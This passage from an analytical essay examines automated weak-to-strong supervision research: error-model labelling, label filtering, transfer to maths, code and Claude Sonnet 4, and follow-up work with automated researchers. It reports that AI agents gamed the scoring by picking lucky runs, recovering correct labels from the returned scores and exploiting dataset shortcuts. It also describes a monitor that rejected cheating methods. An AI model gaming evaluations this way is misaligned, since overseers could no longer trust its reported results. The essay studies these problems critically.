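0.6 × 0.2 / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 0.27,

so the program trains the student towards B, against the teacher's label. With *t* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.05, the result would be 0.83 and the teacher's choice would stand. If the teacher were guessing, *t* and *f* would be equal and the result would be the student's own 20%.

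The program trains the student on these probabilities, uses the student's predictions to re-estimate the teacher's error rates, and recalculates the labels. It does this twice. The finished student answers new questions without the error model.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem suggests that estimating error rates without correct answers requires some assumption. The program assumes that the student's judgements are informative and that its mistakes differ from the teacher's. It looks for the error rates that make the teacher's labels most probable given the student's judgements. If the teacher often contradicts a confident student on a certain kind of example, the program assigns the teacher a high error rate there, even if the student is wrong.

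When the teacher and student make the same mistake, the method makes the student more certain of it. Suppose both prefer a long but inferior reply, the student gives that reply a 90% chance of being the better one, and the program has estimated that the teacher is right 90% of the time. The probability then rises to 0.9 × 0.9 / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), or about 0.99.

### Filtering labels by how well they fit

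Wen and colleagues' other three methods keep the teacher's labels but rely on some more than others. One trains on half of the examples, favouring those whose labels a simple classifier can predict from the student's activations and whose nearest neighbours in those activations have the same label. It had a PGR of 0.75. Another trains first on the labels the teacher was most confident about, then more gently on all of them, and scored 0.68. The third measures how far the training penalty on each example falls during a trial run, then softens the labels of the examples where it falls least. It scored 0.62.

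These filters are good at finding random errors, because an isolated wrong label is hard to predict and does not match its neighbours. A systematic error can pass every filter. Among the 1,000 marked answers, the 100 confident wrong answers share a feature, so a classifier can predict their wrong labels from it, and the training penalty on them falls quickly. If the labeller is also confident about them, the confidence-based filter will tend to keep them too.

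The filters still recovered between 62% and 75% of the gap. If those scores are sound, much of the damage in this experiment probably came from errors that the student's representations did not predict well. That would agree with Burns and colleagues' suspicion that small models' errors are hard for large models to fit.

### Maths, code and Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues took two methods the agents had found on the chat task and applied them to judging maths solutions and computer programs. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods themselves.

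| Method | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Best method on the chat task | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | Made results worse |

The score of 0.47 was still about double what the researchers had achieved on code by hand. They attribute the second method's failure to its heavy reliance on the student's zero-shot predictions, which are much weaker for code than for maths. The learned error model fits that description, but neither account of the experiment names the method that failed.

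The researchers also tried the learned error model on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's training system and data about which replies are more helpful. Their best attempt improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They found that the untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels.

The method would fail if the student's preferences were weak, as Bayes' rule shows. If the student gives A a 50% chance and the teacher chooses A, with *t* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.4, the updated probability of A is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6, so the teacher's choice stands. The same happens on every example where the student has no opinion and the teacher is better than chance. A student without opinions also provides no information about where the teacher errs.

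Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not elicit all of Sonnet 4's knowledge. They had asked it to answer with only a single letter, A or B, and suggest letting it reason first. That is plausible, but they have not tested it.

Anthropic's summary says this trial used the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats the claim. But according to the research report, the trial used the learned error model, which scored 0.78 on the chat task. The report describes no Sonnet 4 trial of the methods that scored 0.93 and 0.97, so the failure is weaker evidence against those methods than the summary implies.

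### How much the correct labels helped the search

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and the server scored each submission against the correct labels. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned their test set into a validation set, which developers use to choose between methods. The final scores are therefore probably too high. Suppose 100 methods all have a true PGR of 0.5, and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the 100 will score about 0.62 on average. Chance variation of this size could not explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but it could explain some of the differences between the leading methods.

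Some agents also exploited the scoring. They selected lucky runs, used the returned scores to recover correct labels, and found shortcuts in the maths and code data that needed neither the teacher's labels nor the student's knowledge. None of the researchers had predicted these exploits. Limiting submissions would have prevented them only if the limit were around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries, and the researchers ran the main search on the chat task because it was harder to exploit.

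Even when entries are honest, the search can make choices that a developer with only the labeller's judgements could not. Two students could fit the teacher's labels equally well and give perfectly symmetric answers, although one has learned to prefer better replies and the other longer ones. The server would give the first a higher PGR, so the agent would keep the method that produced it. If the server scored agreement with the teacher instead, the search would select the method whose student best imitated the teacher.

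A fair reply is that correct answers are needed only to find a method, which can then be used on tasks where nobody has them. But the method must also work on tasks other than the one used in the search, and the results on maths, code and Sonnet 4 are mixed. Wen and colleagues say that their agents are particularly good at finding tricks specific to one dataset or model. Testing on unusual data from the same task does not reliably expose such tricks. On maths and code, methods that exploited patterns in the training data also did well on the harder questions set aside for this test.

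Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to judge work that has no clear measure of success, such as a research plan. No server could then report whether the training had worked, which is the validation problem that Canavan and colleagues describe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* treats Wen's experiment as an early stage of automation, in which agents optimise a measure and people judge whether a higher score still reflects what they want.

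### A small model's errors and a person's

The teacher in this experiment was a model with half a billion parameters. The student was eight times as large and came from a later generation, so it probably disagreed with many of the teacher's mistakes. The methods that scored 0.93 and 0.78 both use such disagreement to decide which labels to discount.

Burns and colleagues warn that people's mistakes may be easier for a capable model to imitate, so they may produce less disagreement. If pretraining has taught the student to accept answers that sound right, as the laypeople in Recchia's study did, the probe and the untrained student will tend to agree with the labeller about persuasive wrong answers, and the methods will give those labels more weight.

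The chat task could also hide a shared bias. In a preference dataset, the correct label is whatever the people or models that judged the replies preferred. If they favoured long replies too much, a student with the same bias would get a higher PGR. Maths and code are better in this respect, because whether an answer is right doesn't depend on what the judges prefer.

### Later experiments with automated researchers

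No independent group seems to have repeated the search. The closest follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), comes from some of the same researchers. It used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy and deception, in small open models. The agents tried to raise scores on public benchmarks instead of learning from a weak teacher's labels, so the study does not test the PGR result. The researchers did try to prevent some of the earlier problems.

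The agents submitted trained models and never saw the test questions. A monitor, also based on Opus 4.8, read the code for each method before training and rejected any that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. For each behaviour, the researchers kept one benchmark that the agents did not know existed. The top method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark in all ten cases, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. Wen's agents searched on a single task, which may help explain why their methods transferred unevenly.

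Chen and colleagues also caution that each reported score is the best of about 150 and therefore too high. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent reran the same method to get a higher score by chance. The study's other version, more narrowly titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), warns that the results may not extend to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise.

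In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8, which then closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5 could try over 50 solutions and see their audit scores, so this success also depended on having a measure to optimise.

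Wen and colleagues conclude that the hard part of such research will shift from thinking of methods to designing good tests. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to design benchmarks. Claude Opus 5, which had no part in the design, scored 98.0 out of 100 on the benchmark that the agent produced without human direction. That score comes from a single run, on a subject the agent chose itself. The agent also designed two versions of a benchmark about whether authors' replies resolve reviewers' criticisms. Opus 5 scored 83.1 on the version for which a person had given the agent a one-sentence brief, and 65.9 on the version for which a person had supplied detailed instructions and source material. An automated reviewer found that one draft benchmark revealed its answers in files that were supposed to contain neutral evidence.
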